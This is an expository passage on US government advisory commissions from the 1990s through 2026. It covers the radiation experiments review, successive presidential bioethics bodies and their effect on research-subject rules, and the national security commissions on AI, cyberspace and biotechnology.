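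The radiation experiments committee mainly reviewed the period from 1944 to May 30, 1974, when the health department issued its first regulations on human subjects. It covered experiments that deliberately exposed people to ionizing radiation, but not routine medical treatment. It also covered deliberate releases into the environment that tested human exposure or its health effects. Clinton's order named thirteen other tests for review, among them the "Green Run" of December 1949, in which the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force studied how radioactive gases spread from the Hanford site in Washington State.

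The committee was less independent than its membership suggests. It reported to the working group, whose members led the agencies under review. The Department of Energy, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, paid its costs. The order also gave the working group most of the President's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the same agencies were responsible for telling Congress what they would do about the committee's advice.

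### Finding the records

Within days of the order, the White House instructed agencies to retrieve and inventory their records of radiation experiments. The Defense Department set up a Radiation Experiments Command Center, which later published the *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records 1944 - 1994*. The center's search covered twenty years beyond the committee's main period.

The records were poorly organized, and many no longer existed. In its final report, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) summarized in 1995, the committee described collecting information from warehouses around the country and working out how the pieces fit together. It nevertheless praised the working group for making federal records available. The committee's staff also searched government archives, interviewed participants in Cold War medical research and listened to hours of public testimony,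 so the committee did not rely entirely on what agencies chose to send.

Much of the material was secret. In April 1995 Clinton signed Executive Order 12958, which directed agencies to review and declassify thousands of documents, including some on radiation experiments. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the administration's formal reply to the committee, reported that the committee had transferred more than a million pages to the National Archives. The administration had put 300,000 of them online in searchable form and planned to add 200,000 more.

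The CIA was the hardest agency for outsiders to check. The committee asked for an independent review of the CIA's recordkeeping and of all its documents on human radiation experiments, which suggests the committee was not ready to rely on the agency's own search. The National Archives took on the recordkeeping review.

The committee concluded that the government had conducted several thousand human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1975. Most had advanced medical science and probably harmed no one, but researchers had conducted some unethically. The total is imprecise partly because records were lost or destroyed.

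### Two studies of current research

The committee could also sample experiments from after May 1974, but needed the working group's agreement to inquire further into them. It used this authority to study whether the rules of the 1990s protected people, and published the results of two studies in its final report.

In one study for the radiation experiments committee, reviewers drew a random sample of 125 federally supported projects and examined the available documents on each, including consent forms. They found no apparent difference between radiation research and other research in the treatment of subjects. Most minimal-risk projects had minor problems or none. Some complicated, higher-risk projects had excellent consent forms, but others had forms that left out important information or were misleading about how taking part would affect a person's life.

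For the second study, interviewers asked nearly 1,900 outpatients at private and federal hospitals whether they had ever been research subjects, and why they had agreed or refused. The interviews were needed because documents cannot show what a researcher told a patient or what the patient understood. The interviewers found little evidence that researchers had pressured patients, and some patients had turned down invitations to take part. But some seriously ill patients seemed to expect far more benefit from research than it was likely to give them. The sample included only people who were still receiving care, who may have been more trusting than those who had left.

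On February 17, 1994, before these results were available, Clinton's *Memorandum on Research Involving Human Subjects* (1994) directed every agency to review its compliance with the Common Rule and immediately stop any experiment that did not fully comply. The memorandum set no deadline for the review and required no report, so outsiders could not tell from it how thoroughly agencies had checked. The committee's studies provided some independent evidence, but 125 projects were too few to check each agency.

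### What the government accepted

The committee made 18 recommendations. Clinton apologized to the subjects on behalf of the government when he received the report. The full reply came about 17 months later, in March 1997, after the Federal Advisory Committee Act's one-year deadline. According to the Department of Energy, the administration had adopted most of the recommendations. The table lists the main recommendations.

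| Committee's recommendation | Administration's reply in 1997 |
|---|---|
| Organize the records and open them to the public | Had moved them to the National Archives and put some online |
| Review the CIA's records independently | National Archives review under way; the CIA's inspector general had reported on the agency's human experiments |
| Strengthen protection of future subjects | Was issuing a directive on secret research; had passed broader questions to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission |
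| Apologize to all subjects | Clinton had apologized |
| Compensate the families of 18 people injected with plutonium | Had settled with the 16 families that came forward |
| Compensate subjects of certain other experiments | Could not identify the participants, and neither could the committee |
| Consider compensating more uranium miners | Would propose changes to the law and regulations |

"Adopted" covered both finished work and promises. The administration had completed much of what it could do on its own authority, such as apologizing, settling claims and publishing files. Changes that needed new regulations or a statute were still proposals. For secret research, Clinton told agencies to propose rules that would end waivers of informed consent, disclose the sponsoring agency to subjects and require permanent records. Agencies would also have to report each year how many secret projects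 they had and how many people took part, a count the President's Commission had wanted for all federal research.

### A deadline before there was a commission

The health and energy departments proposed a new bioethics commission to the White House science office in 1993, before the radiation report, partly because Congress had asked them for an advisory committee on genetic privacy. The science office published a draft charter in August 1994. The radiation committee added the argument that someone needed to keep ethical standards consistent across agencies.

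*Executive Order 12975* (1995) created the commission and required every agency that conducted, supported or regulated research on people to review its own protections promptly, taking account of the radiation committee's recommendations. Each agency then had 120 days from October 3, 1995, to report to the commission the results of its review and the improvements it had planned or proposed.

The 120 days ended on January 31, 1996, when the commission still had no members. The White House announced the appointments in July 1996, as BioCentury's *The national bioethics committee; Light's out for reform* (1996) reported. The commission first met on October 4, a year and a day after Clinton signed the order and halfway through its original two-year term. Clinton extended the term to October 1999 and then to October 2001.

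The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had eighteen members after Clinton raised the limit from fifteen. Harold Shapiro, the president of Princeton University, chaired it. Its members included Alexander Capron, who had directed the staff of the President's Commission and chaired the committee that collapsed in 1989. The commission advised the White House's National Science and Technology Council and needed the council's approval to choose additional subjects. The health department supported the commission and, by the end of the decade, provided its entire budget of about $2 million a year.

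The commission's independence from the health department was again a problem. For most of 1997 its acting executive director, William Raub, was also a full-time deputy assistant secretary in the department, which ran or paid for much of the research whose rules the commission was reviewing. The National Commission had asked a director with a similar conflict to resign in 1975, but Shapiro thanked Raub for his leadership.

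### How the agencies complied

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's first task was to review the agencies' reports. According to its *1996-1997 Annual Report* (1998), those reports led the commission to survey the agencies itself on how far they followed the Common Rule. Raub (1997) told a congressional hearing that findings on human subjects could be ready by October 1997.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission released its preliminary findings in May 1999, more than three years after the agencies' reporting deadline, in the *NBAC Summary of Preliminary Findings*. The summary does not give the number of agencies that reported on time or the number that reported at all. The commission wrote that agencies had begun to respond in 1996 and had taken steps to strengthen their protections as well as describe them. The commission could not have received any reports before it had members,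 so its follow-up request probably did more than the deadline to get agencies to respond.

The commission found that every agency that sponsored a substantial amount of biomedical research had put in place the Common Rule's requirements for advance approval and continuing review by a local board, but that several agencies that sponsored behavioral and other nonmedical research had not fully implemented the rule. It noted that people who take part in such research can lose their jobs or insurance, have private information exposed or even be imprisoned. It also found that researchers had conducted nonmedical studies of more than minimal risk on vulnerable people, and that agencies without the health department's extra protections had funded some of these studies.

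Many agencies called the Common Rule confusing, or too burdensome for the small amount of research they sponsored. Nearly all the agencies working toward compliance told the commission that they could not improve protection for research subjects without more staff and visible support from their department heads. Some wanted a central authority to interpret the regulation for everyone. The commission agreed, because each department still had to adopt any improvement separately, as it had done with the original text.

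The President's order had made agencies review their own practice, and it gave the commission more to work with than a letter from a new advisory body might have. But Clinton had told every agency in February 1994 to ensure that it complied fully with the Common Rule, and five years later several still did not. The commission attributed this to a lack of staff, clarity and leadership, none of which the President's instruction had provided.

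### Advice that nobody had to answer

On February 24, 1997, the day after news broke that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Clinton asked the commission to review the legal and ethical issues and report within ninety days. The commission stopped its work on human subjects for several months. Philippidis, an editor at Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, later observed that political pressure sometimes decides what bioethics panels study. In this case the pressure came from the President, for whom the commission worked, and it brought the commission more public attention than a survey of regulations could have.

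The National Bioethics Advisory Commission returned to human subjects, and in December 1998 it made 21 recommendations on research involving people whose mental disorders may affect their ability to make decisions. The topic was close to that of the National Commission's stalled 1978 report on people in mental institutions.

The government circulated the new report to agencies for comment. According to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *1998–1999 Biennial Report*, no agency had acted on any of the 21 recommendations by the time the biennial report went to press, although NIH had issued guidance on similar issues. In October 1999 the commission, which had no power to require a response, wrote to several departments and asked them to respond to its recommendations within 180 days, the same limit the forcing clauses had set by law.

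Recommendations fared better when an office could use them without writing a new regulation. In August 1999 the commission published 23 recommendations on research with stored blood and tissue, and estimated that the country held nearly 300 million samples. The federal Office for Human Research Protections began to cite the commission's advice when researchers asked whether a sample counted as identifiable. Like the Belmont Report, the advice was useful to a permanent office in its daily work.

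### The RAND evaluation

Elisa Eiseman's study for the research organization RAND, *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), traced how the President, Congress, government agencies, professional societies and foundations, other countries and international organizations responded to each of the commission's six reports, which together made 120 recommendations. This method can detect more kinds of influence than Gray's search for citations to earlier commissions, including influence abroad. It is weaker at showing cause, because an agency may have its own reasons for adopting a rule that a commission recommended. Eiseman had also been a senior research analyst on the staff of the commission she was evaluating, and had written background papers for it.

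She found that Congress had passed no legislation based on the commission's recommendations. But agencies that funded a major part of federal research on people, especially NIH, had adopted several of the recommendations and issued guidelines based on them.

The cloning report came closest to producing a law. Clinton had barred federal money for cloning human beings within days of the news of the cloned sheep. The commission delivered its report on June 9, 1997. According to a White House account, Clinton that day sent Congress a draft bill that followed the report's principal recommendations. A draft in the papers of the White House Domestic Policy Council would have ended the bill's ban after five years and required the commission to report on the science and ethics six months before that. The commission's term was due to end in October 1999, more than two years before such a report could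 have been due. Congress did not pass the bill, so the ban on federal funds remained, but no equivalent ban applied to private laboratories.

In September 1999 the commission recommended that the government fund research on stem cells from two sources, fetal tissue after abortion and embryos left over from infertility treatment. It wanted federal money to cover both obtaining and studying the cells, under national oversight. NIH accepted part of this in guidelines it issued in August 2000. Scientists could receive grants to study cells that others had taken from embryos, but not to extract the cells, because Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. Japan adopted a stem cell policy that paralleled the commission's recommendations, and a British bioethics council endorsed several of them.

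The report on human participants had the widest scope of the commission's reports. Clinton asked for it in September 1999, after the commission had told him that many people in privately funded research had no federal protection. The commission published it in August 2001, under a new President and less than two months before it closed. According to Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*, the report called for a federal law to protect participants in both public and private research, and for a single independent office to oversee all such research. Both proposals required legislation, and Congress enacted neither.

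A later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, acknowledged how much the National Bioethics Advisory Commission and its successor under President George W. Bush had done, but questioned their value if the main disputes remained unresolved. A National Academies working group cited the RAND study, among other assessments, as evidence that bioethics commissions had influenced agency guidelines, professional policies, and state and federal law. RAND's findings on this commission support the claim about guidelines, but its finding on Congress counts against the claim about federal law.

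### A directive compared with a forcing clause

A presidential directive can be stronger than a forcing clause, which only requires agencies to respond to advice. Clinton could order agencies to open files, hand over documents and stop research that broke the rules. The radiation committee benefited most because its search for records had the President's attention and the support of eight agency heads, and its main tasks were within the executive branch's power.

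Clinton's orders did not require agencies to respond to each recommendation. Agencies had to report their own plans to the bioethics commission before it had given them any advice. They had no deadline for answering its later recommendations and did not have to publish reasons for refusing them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act still required a reply within one year, but Clinton had delegated that duty to the health secretary, whose department was a main target of the advice. The orders expressly gave nobody a right to enforce them in court, and a later President could ignore or revoke them.

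Two commissions made similar recommendations about research on people with mental disorders, which allows a rough comparison. The forcing clause applied to the National Commission's 1978 report, and the health department at least published proposed regulations afterward. No such clause applied to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's 1998 report, and a year later the commission was still writing to departments to ask for an answer. Neither report led to a final federal regulation.

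## Presidential bioethics bodies, 2001 to 2017

When the National Bioethics Advisory Commission closed in October 2001, President George W. Bush replaced it with the President's Council on Bioethics. In 2009 President Barack Obama replaced the Council with the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which worked until he left office in January 2017. Both presidents created their bodies by executive order and appointed all the members, and neither order required agencies to respond to recommendations. Bush wanted a body that would explore moral questions, while Obama wanted one that would recommend policies.

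### The President's Council on Bioethics

President George W. Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics in August 2001, in the same speech in which he limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. The physician and philosopher Leon Kass chaired it until 2005, when the physician Edmund Pellegrino succeeded him.

*Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Council the task of "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of new biomedical science. Members were to describe competing moral positions fully and could offer several views on an issue instead of agreeing on one. The order allowed up to 18 members, none of them federal employees. Agencies had to provide information if the chair asked, but the Council had no mandate to conduct surveys and no role in devising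 agencies' regulations.

All 17 members of the President's Council on Bioethics who took a position in its 2002 report on cloning wanted to ban cloning to produce children. Ten also wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, while seven wanted to allow that research under regulation. The report explained both sides' reasoning at length, and Congress enacted neither proposal.

The Council's practical work included a 2004 review of how federal agencies, states and professional societies oversaw fertility treatment and embryo research. The Council recommended better data collection and a few narrow bans. In 2005 it described ways to obtain stem cells without destroying embryos. In June 2007 Bush ordered the health secretary to support such research and consider the techniques the Council had described. The Council's advice reached an agency in this case because the President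 already wanted an alternative to embryo research.

Bush extended the Council with further orders in 2003, 2005 and 2007, according to the notes to his original order in the Federal Register. In June 2009 Obama's administration told the members it no longer needed their services. A spokesperson said Obama wanted a body that would offer practical policy options.

### The Presidential Commission

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13521* on November 24, 2009. It directed the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to recommend "any legal, regulatory, or policy actions" it thought appropriate. In the announcement, *President Obama Establishes New Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*, he promised "practical and policy-related analyses." Amy Gutmann, a political theorist and president of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the commission, and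 James Wagner, president of Emory University, was vice chair.

The commission had at most 13 members, and one to three of them had to be bioethicists or scientists from the executive branch. Obama filled all three places, choosing officials from the Department of Homeland Security, the NIH and the Army. They knew how agencies worked, but the commission later reviewed research by their own departments, among others. HHS also housed and funded the commission and appointed its executive director.

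The two bodies differed less in practice than in the executive orders that created them. Brian and Cook-Deegan argue that both put public deliberation ahead of policy impact, and that Obama's commission treated public engagement and education as its main mission. That commission's first report included many proposals for public discussion alongside its requests to agencies.

### The synthetic biology review of 2010

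Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to build organisms or biological systems with new functions. On May 20, 2010, the J. Craig Venter Institute, a private research organization, announced that it had made a bacterium's entire genome from chemicals and inserted it into a cell of another species, where it replicated. Some news coverage described this as creating life. Obama wrote to the Presidential Commission the same day, asking it to report within six months on the field's benefits, risks and ethical limits, and on any action the government should take.

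The commission held public meetings in Washington, Philadelphia and Atlanta, received nearly 40 written comments and consulted agency officials. *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (Gutmann, 2011) gives the report's release date as December 16, about four weeks past the deadline.

In *New Directions* (2010), the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues concluded that the J. Craig Venter Institute had not created life, because its researchers had copied, with changes, the genome of an existing species and needed a living cell to receive it. The commission saw no reason for a moratorium, a new agency or more federal regulation at that time. It preferred "prudent vigilance," in which officials assess risks before and during a project and tighten or relax limits as they learn more.

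The report made 18 recommendations. For seven of them, the commission asked the government to finish an initial review within 18 months, by mid-June 2012, and publish the results.

| Recommendation | What the government should review | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal spending on synthetic biology, including research on risks and ethics | A central body such as the Executive Office of the President |
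| 3 | Whether licensing and sharing practices keep basic results available | Executive Office, with NIH, the Department of Energy, NASA and the patent office |
| 5 | How agencies assess risk, and any gaps that affect outdoor release | Executive Office, through an interagency process |
| 9 | Ethics training for researchers outside medicine, such as engineers | Executive Office, with the national academies of science and engineering |
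| 11 | How well institutions' oversight of research works | Executive Office, with NIH and other funders |
| 12 | Safety and security risks, including those from amateur biologists | Executive Office, with Homeland Security and the FBI |
| 17 | Whether research risks fall unfairly on some groups | Executive Office, with other agencies |

The other eleven recommendations had no deadline. The commission wanted NIH and the Department of Energy to keep choosing projects through peer review, and the State Department to continue talks with other governments. It asked for a risk assessment before any outdoor release, with possible exceptions for emergencies or products equivalent to approved ones. It also asked the White House to examine containment methods, such as "suicide genes" that would limit an organism's life span. If the safety and security review found serious unmanaged risks, the commission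 wanted the government to consider making some oversight rules compulsory for all researchers, regardless of who funded them. Several proposals addressed people outside government, including one for a private organization to fact-check public claims about the field.

Recommendation 4 asked the Executive Office to choose a body or process that would coordinate synthetic biology policy across the government. Ten other recommendations depended on this one because the commission described each as part of the same coordinated approach. Unless the White House put someone in charge, nobody was responsible for most of the report. The commission said the coordinating office needed enough authority to bring all the relevant agencies together, but it did not name an office for the job.

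In an open letter, 58 civil society organizations criticized the report for asking too little. They objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it. They also said that suicide genes could not guarantee safety and that self-regulation by scientists amounted to no regulation. The commission had considered a strict precautionary approach but rejected it as "overly wary" because it would block useful work until researchers had ruled out every risk.

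### The Wilson Center's scorecard

The Wilson Center, a policy research institution in Washington, published an online scorecard in February 2012 to track the government's progress on the 18 recommendations. Staff of its Synthetic Biology Project looked for federal activity on each one, judged how far it met the commission's request, and updated the results. Readers could contribute information.

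In its first results, the project marked none of the recommendations as fulfilled and found no federal activity on seven, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card*. The Center, one of the 58 organizations that had criticized the report, published these figures about four months before the commission's deadline, so unfulfilled recommendations were not necessarily late.

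The Wilson Center's 2016 retrospective, *The Synthetic Biology Project at the Wilson Center*, reported that the government had fully completed relatively few recommendations within the 18 months. Most were still unfulfilled in February 2016, more than five years after the report.

The scorecard measured activity, and the project's staff, who had testified to the commission, decided what counted. Some recommendations were also hard to score. Agencies could hardly "complete" a recommendation to continue peer review, and the government did not control the private fact-checking organization. A low total therefore overstates how much officials neglected.

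The funding review is a better test because the commission had asked for a specific product by a specific date. The scorecard listed "no activities identified" by the Executive Office on this recommendation, according to a news summary from the Center for Genetics and Society. In 2011, the Wilson Center's project compiled its own analysis of federal spending, which it updated in 2015. According to the update, research on risks and research on ethical, legal and social questions each received 1 percent or less of the total. A small outside group had produced much of the information that the commission wanted from the White House, so the difficulty of the task is unlikely to explain the government's inaction.

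In July 2015, three years after the commission's deadline, the White House began to update the Coordinated Framework for biotechnology products, which partly overlapped with the recommended review of risk assessment.

### The 2011 principles for emerging technologies

The White House already had a committee that might have coordinated the work on synthetic biology, the Emerging Technologies Interagency Policy Coordination Committee, which it formed in 2010. Its members were senior officials from about 20 agencies, and the White House science office, the budget office's regulatory review staff and the US Trade Representative's office led it. The committee considered technologies that fell under several agencies' statutes, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

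On March 11, 2011, the heads of the science office and the regulatory review staff and the chief agricultural trade negotiator sent agencies a memorandum containing the committee's principles for regulation and oversight. They told agencies, as far as the law allowed, to:

- base decisions on the best available scientific evidence
- give the public a chance to take part, and tell it about benefits and risks
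- weigh the costs of regulation against its benefits
- leave room to change a rule as evidence accumulated
- coordinate with one another, with the states and with other countries
- use existing legal authority where possible, and consider not regulating where a technology raised no significant new issue

The principles resembled the commission's preference for "regulatory parsimony," meaning only as much oversight as is necessary. But the memorandum guided agencies that were already considering a rule, whereas the commission had asked the government to find out what agencies were doing and publish the findings. An agency could therefore follow every principle without producing any of the seven reviews. In June 2011 the same offices issued a second memorandum that applied the approach to nanotechnology.

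### The survey behind *Moral Science*

In 2010 the historian Susan Reverby revealed experiments that the US Public Health Service ran in Guatemala from 1946 to 1948. Researchers had deliberately exposed soldiers, prisoners, psychiatric patients and sex workers to sexually transmitted diseases without their consent. Obama expressed regret to Guatemala's president, and on November 24 he asked the Presidential Commission to investigate the experiments and judge whether current rules protected people in federally supported research. The commission reported on Guatemala in September 2011 and on current research that December.

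The commission quickly found that nobody had a list of the research it was supposed to judge. In early spring 2011 Gutmann wrote to the 18 departments and agencies that followed the Common Rule. She asked for the title, number of participants, funding, and number and location of sites for each project they had supported in fiscal year 2010 and, if possible, in the four years before. A contractor built a website that checked the files agencies uploaded and returned any with errors.

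Seventeen of the 18 agencies supplied project data, though some of their files were incomplete. The CIA withheld its data, saying they were confidential, although not classified. It told the commission that all of its research on people took place in the United States. Agencies had more than six months to reply, but the University of Virginia reported that the Pentagon needed more than seven.

In *Moral Science* (2011), the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues reported that the federal government supported 55,386 research projects with human participants in 2010. The table gives the number of projects for the five largest supporters of research and the Department of Energy, and the share of projects for which each could report how many people took part and in which country.

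| Agency | Projects, 2010 | Number of participants known | Country known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 26,651 | 8.5% | 96% |
| Veterans Affairs | 15,415 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Defense | 7,084 | 0.5% | 100% |
| National Science Foundation | 3,051 | 0% | 100% |
| Education | 1,969 | 0% | 84% |
| Energy | 363 | 95% | 100% |
| All 17 agencies | 55,386 | 5.5% | 70% |

The total is not an exact count of studies, because some agencies listed individual studies and others listed grants, which can pay for several studies. The locations missing from Veterans Affairs' data are less worrying than they look, because the department explained that its research normally took place in the United States. But few agencies could say how many people took part in their research, and some could not connect a study to its funding. In 1981 the President's Commission had been unable to find out how many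 people took part in federal research, and thirty years later the government still did not know.

The Department of Energy had kept a database of its research on people and could answer nearly every question. It supported relatively little such research, but its answers show that an agency could keep these records if it chose to.

The commission concluded that the rules "generally appear to protect people from avoidable harm or unethical treatment." Because of the missing data, it could not say that all federal research gave people the best protection. It had no time to visit research sites or interview investigators, so its favorable finding rested mainly on the rules themselves and HHS enforcement records.

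### What followed from the survey

The commission asked each agency to publish the title, investigator, location and funding of every project, and asked HHS's Office for Human Research Protections or another body to run a website linking the agencies' lists. It chose linked lists over a single new database because of the cost.

On March 15, 2013, the commission posted its own data, more than 250,000 entries covering five years. *The Presidential Bioethics Commission's Database of Human Subjects Research*, by Groman and Sugarman, reported that the commission would not update the data. Some agencies had tracking systems or were building them, but a central website was "still several steps away," and no permanent office had taken over the work. Groman was the commission's associate director and Sugarman had advised it, so they had no evident reason to understate its influence.

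The commission also recommended more research on whether the rules protected people, a recommendation that was easier for an agency to carry out with existing funds. NIH cited it in a notice offering grants for bioethics research, according to NIH's *Past Clinical Research Policy News*.

The commission also found that the government had often left earlier advice unanswered. The National Commission, the President's Commission, the radiation experiments committee and the National Bioethics Advisory Commission had all endorsed compensation for people injured in research, but the Presidential Commission found no clear government response. It therefore asked the White House science office or another suitable body to respond to most of the commission's recommendations, either by making changes or by publishing reasons for not doing so. A forcing clause would have required this choice, but the commission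 only requested it and set no deadline.

### The 2017 revision of the Common Rule

HHS and the White House science office had begun to revise the Common Rule before the commission reported. On July 26, 2011, they published an early notice asking for comments on ideas for reform. The commission endorsed several of these ideas in *Moral Science* five months later.

*The Ethical Imperialism of Moral Science*, a Hastings Center essay, argued that the commission was working against the reform. According to the essay, regulators had acknowledged the dangers of applying one set of ethics to every field, while the commission still treated medical experiments as the model for all research with people. The commission did hold that the same ethical principles apply everywhere, and roughly a quarter of the projects it counted were outside health. But it also supported matching the intensity of review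 to a study's risk, which would ease the burden on surveys and interviews.

Agencies published a formal proposal in September 2015 and received more than 2,100 comments. Sixteen departments and agencies issued the final rule on January 19, 2017, the day before Obama left office. Most of its requirements took effect two years later.

| What the commission wanted in 2011 | What the 2017 rule did |
|---|---|
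| End repeated review of certain lower-risk studies | Ended it for most of them |
| Make a single review board the norm for studies at several sites | Required one for most such studies in the United States from January 2020 |
| Offer consent form templates in clear language | Offered no templates, but required forms to begin with key information and clinical trials to post a form online |
| Add a section on investigators' responsibilities | Added none |
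| Work toward a shared system for reporting harm to participants | Created none |

The commission's recommendations match the revised rule most closely where regulators had already proposed the same changes in their own notice. The commission and other advisers suggested adding a section on investigators, but the agencies did not adopt it. The revision took five and a half years from the first notice, compared with almost ten for the original rule, but this time the agencies had a common text to amend and a standing office at HHS to lead the work.

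### No successor after 2017

Obama's order set the Presidential Commission to expire after two years unless the President extended it, which he did several times. Bush and Obama had each replaced an earlier President's body with one suited to his own views, but President Trump let the commission lapse in 2017 and did not replace it. His administration gave no formal explanation, and the law did not require one. Congress had not created a bioethics commission since the committee that collapsed in 1989, so no law required the President to appoint members, and a President who did not want such advice could let a commission expire without publicly abolishing it. President Biden did not appoint a successor either.

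Some bioethicists who had served on earlier bodies argued for a new one. In 2017 the Hastings Center published essays on the subject, including one by Alexander Capron on how to build the next commission. In the same collection, Brian and Cook-Deegan warned against judging such bodies only by the laws and regulations they produced. They argued that a commission can also give politicians time to think while tempers cool, or take a position that makes a politician's own look moderate. Their example was a 1994 NIH panel on embryo research. President Clinton rejected its most controversial proposal within hours and adopted many of the others.

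A commission can give a President a foil or buy him time, but he might not miss it, because he can get both in other ways and agencies can get expert advice elsewhere. In 2020, for example, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government, how to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines fairly. A commission's access to information, which Brian and Cook-Deegan call distinctive, is harder to replace. The National Academies can ask agencies for records, but no presidential order directs every agency to supply them, as Obama's order did for his commission.

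Others regretted the loss of the Council's broader moral inquiry. In July 2026 the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026), an advocacy group critical of some reproductive technologies, welcomed a Senate bill for a commission on human dignity as a revival of the Council's tradition. Its director, Kallie Fell, said that legislators needed a forum to consider what emerging technologies should do as well as what they can do.

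## National security commissions on cyberspace, AI and biotechnology, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, the year after the last presidential bioethics commission lapsed, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. The act for fiscal year 2022 added the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). These national security commissions wrote chiefly for Congress and drafted bills to go with their recommendations, whereas the bioethics commissions had mostly advised agencies, the President or the public.

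### Members and tasks

President Trump signed the 2019 act on August 13, 2018. It directed the AI commission to review advances in AI and machine learning and to report within six months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). Congress also wanted advice on the ethics and risks of military AI. The commission needed far more than six months. It issued recommendations along the way and published its final report in March 2021, about two and a half years after the signing.

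Leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of the AI commission's fifteen members, the Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. No sitting legislator served. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair.

The Solarium Commission had a more varied membership. Its four executive branch members were the FBI director and the deputy heads of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the national intelligence office. The Justice Department later told these four not to vote. Congressional leaders appointed four legislators and six outside experts, and Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher were co-chairs. Congress asked the commission for a strategy against major cyberattacks. It proposed "layered cyber deterrence," which meant influencing how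 other states behave, denying attackers any benefit and penalizing them.

Section 1091 of the 2022 act placed the biotechnology commission in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Congress told it to consider the "methods, means, and investments" that the country needed to develop biotechnology and keep it secure. Its twelve members include four legislators, Senators Todd Young (the chair) and Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna.

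| | AI commission | Solarium Commission | Biotechnology commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Defense act for 2019 | Defense act for 2019 | Defense act for 2022 |
| Branch | Executive | Legislative, in the Justice Department's view | Legislative |
| Members | 15, none of them legislators | 14, including 4 legislators and 4 senior officials | 12, including 4 legislators |
| Main report | March 2021 | March 2020 | April 2025 |
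| Closing date | October 2021 | Late 2021 | December 31, 2026 |

The 1985 bioethics law put legislators on a separate board above the experts, and the legislators fought over appointments. On the Solarium and biotechnology commissions, legislators and experts worked on the same recommendations, and the legislators could then promote them in their own committees.

### Draft bills and the defense act

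A commission's advice usually reached the statute book in four steps:

1. The members voted on recommendations. At one meeting the AI commission unanimously approved 35 of them, as Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations* reported.
2. For recommendations that needed a new law, the staff wrote the statutory language. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had one appendix of funding figures and another of draft legislative text.
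3. Legislators introduced the text as a separate bill or asked the House or Senate Armed Services Committee to put it in that year's defense bill.
4. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on a single text, which Congress passed and sent to the President.

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, while most separate bills fail. A provision in the act can therefore become law without winning a majority on its own. A commission that writes draft text must also decide which official has to do what, and by when. The bioethics commissions often left these details to agencies.

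An agency can refuse a commission's recommendation under a forcing clause, but not once Congress enacts it. A commission's draft text is not binding by itself, because congressional committees can rewrite or ignore it.

The AI commission (NSCAI) had no legislators among its members and relied on contacts with congressional offices. In its *Final Report*, the executive director thanked legislators and their staff for working closely with the commission, and agencies for lending it civilian and military personnel. After the report, the commissioners spent their remaining six months working with the White House, the Pentagon and Congress. They focused on getting proposals into the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

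The AI commission's civilian proposals included a National AI Research Resource to give researchers outside large companies access to computing power and data. Congress used the defense act for 2021 to set up a task force to plan it, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024. That December, however, Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that legislators had left the bill to authorize the full resource out of the defense act for 2025, along with a bill to renew the national quantum research program. The act did authorize over $3 billion to replace Chinese-owned telecommunications equipment in US networks.

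### The National Cyber Director

The best-known Solarium recommendation to become law was for a National Cyber Director in the White House. The Trump administration had abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2018. The commissioners proposed a Senate-confirmed director in March 2020 and later published a separate paper on the office. Congress created the office in the defense act for 2021, which passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. He had objected to other parts of the act.

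In June 2021 the Senate confirmed Chris Inglis, who had been a Solarium commissioner, as the first national cyber director. The office had little money until an infrastructure law gave it $21 million that November. It led the drafting of the national cybersecurity strategy that the Biden administration issued in March 2023. Sean Cairncross became the third director in August 2025.

By then the office had existed for more than four years. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, judged that it was good at bringing agencies together and shaping strategy but could not make them act. The director may review agencies' proposed cybersecurity budgets but cannot move money between departments or resolve conflicts among the security rules that different regulators impose on companies. Ma recommended that the President issue an executive order giving the office authority to convene civilian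 agencies, review their budgets and lead work on making the rules consistent.

The commission had therefore obtained a permanent official with a statutory title, which the 2010 review of synthetic biology never did. The President could still decide by order how much the official can do.

### Five years of Solarium scores

The defense act for 2021 also required the Solarium Commission to review how well the government was carrying out its recommendations and to publish annual updates, a job most commissions don't have. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021, but its former members and staff continued the reviews in a nonprofit project called CSC 2.0. According to CPO Magazine, the project's main funder is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. MeriTalk describes the foundation as the project's leader.

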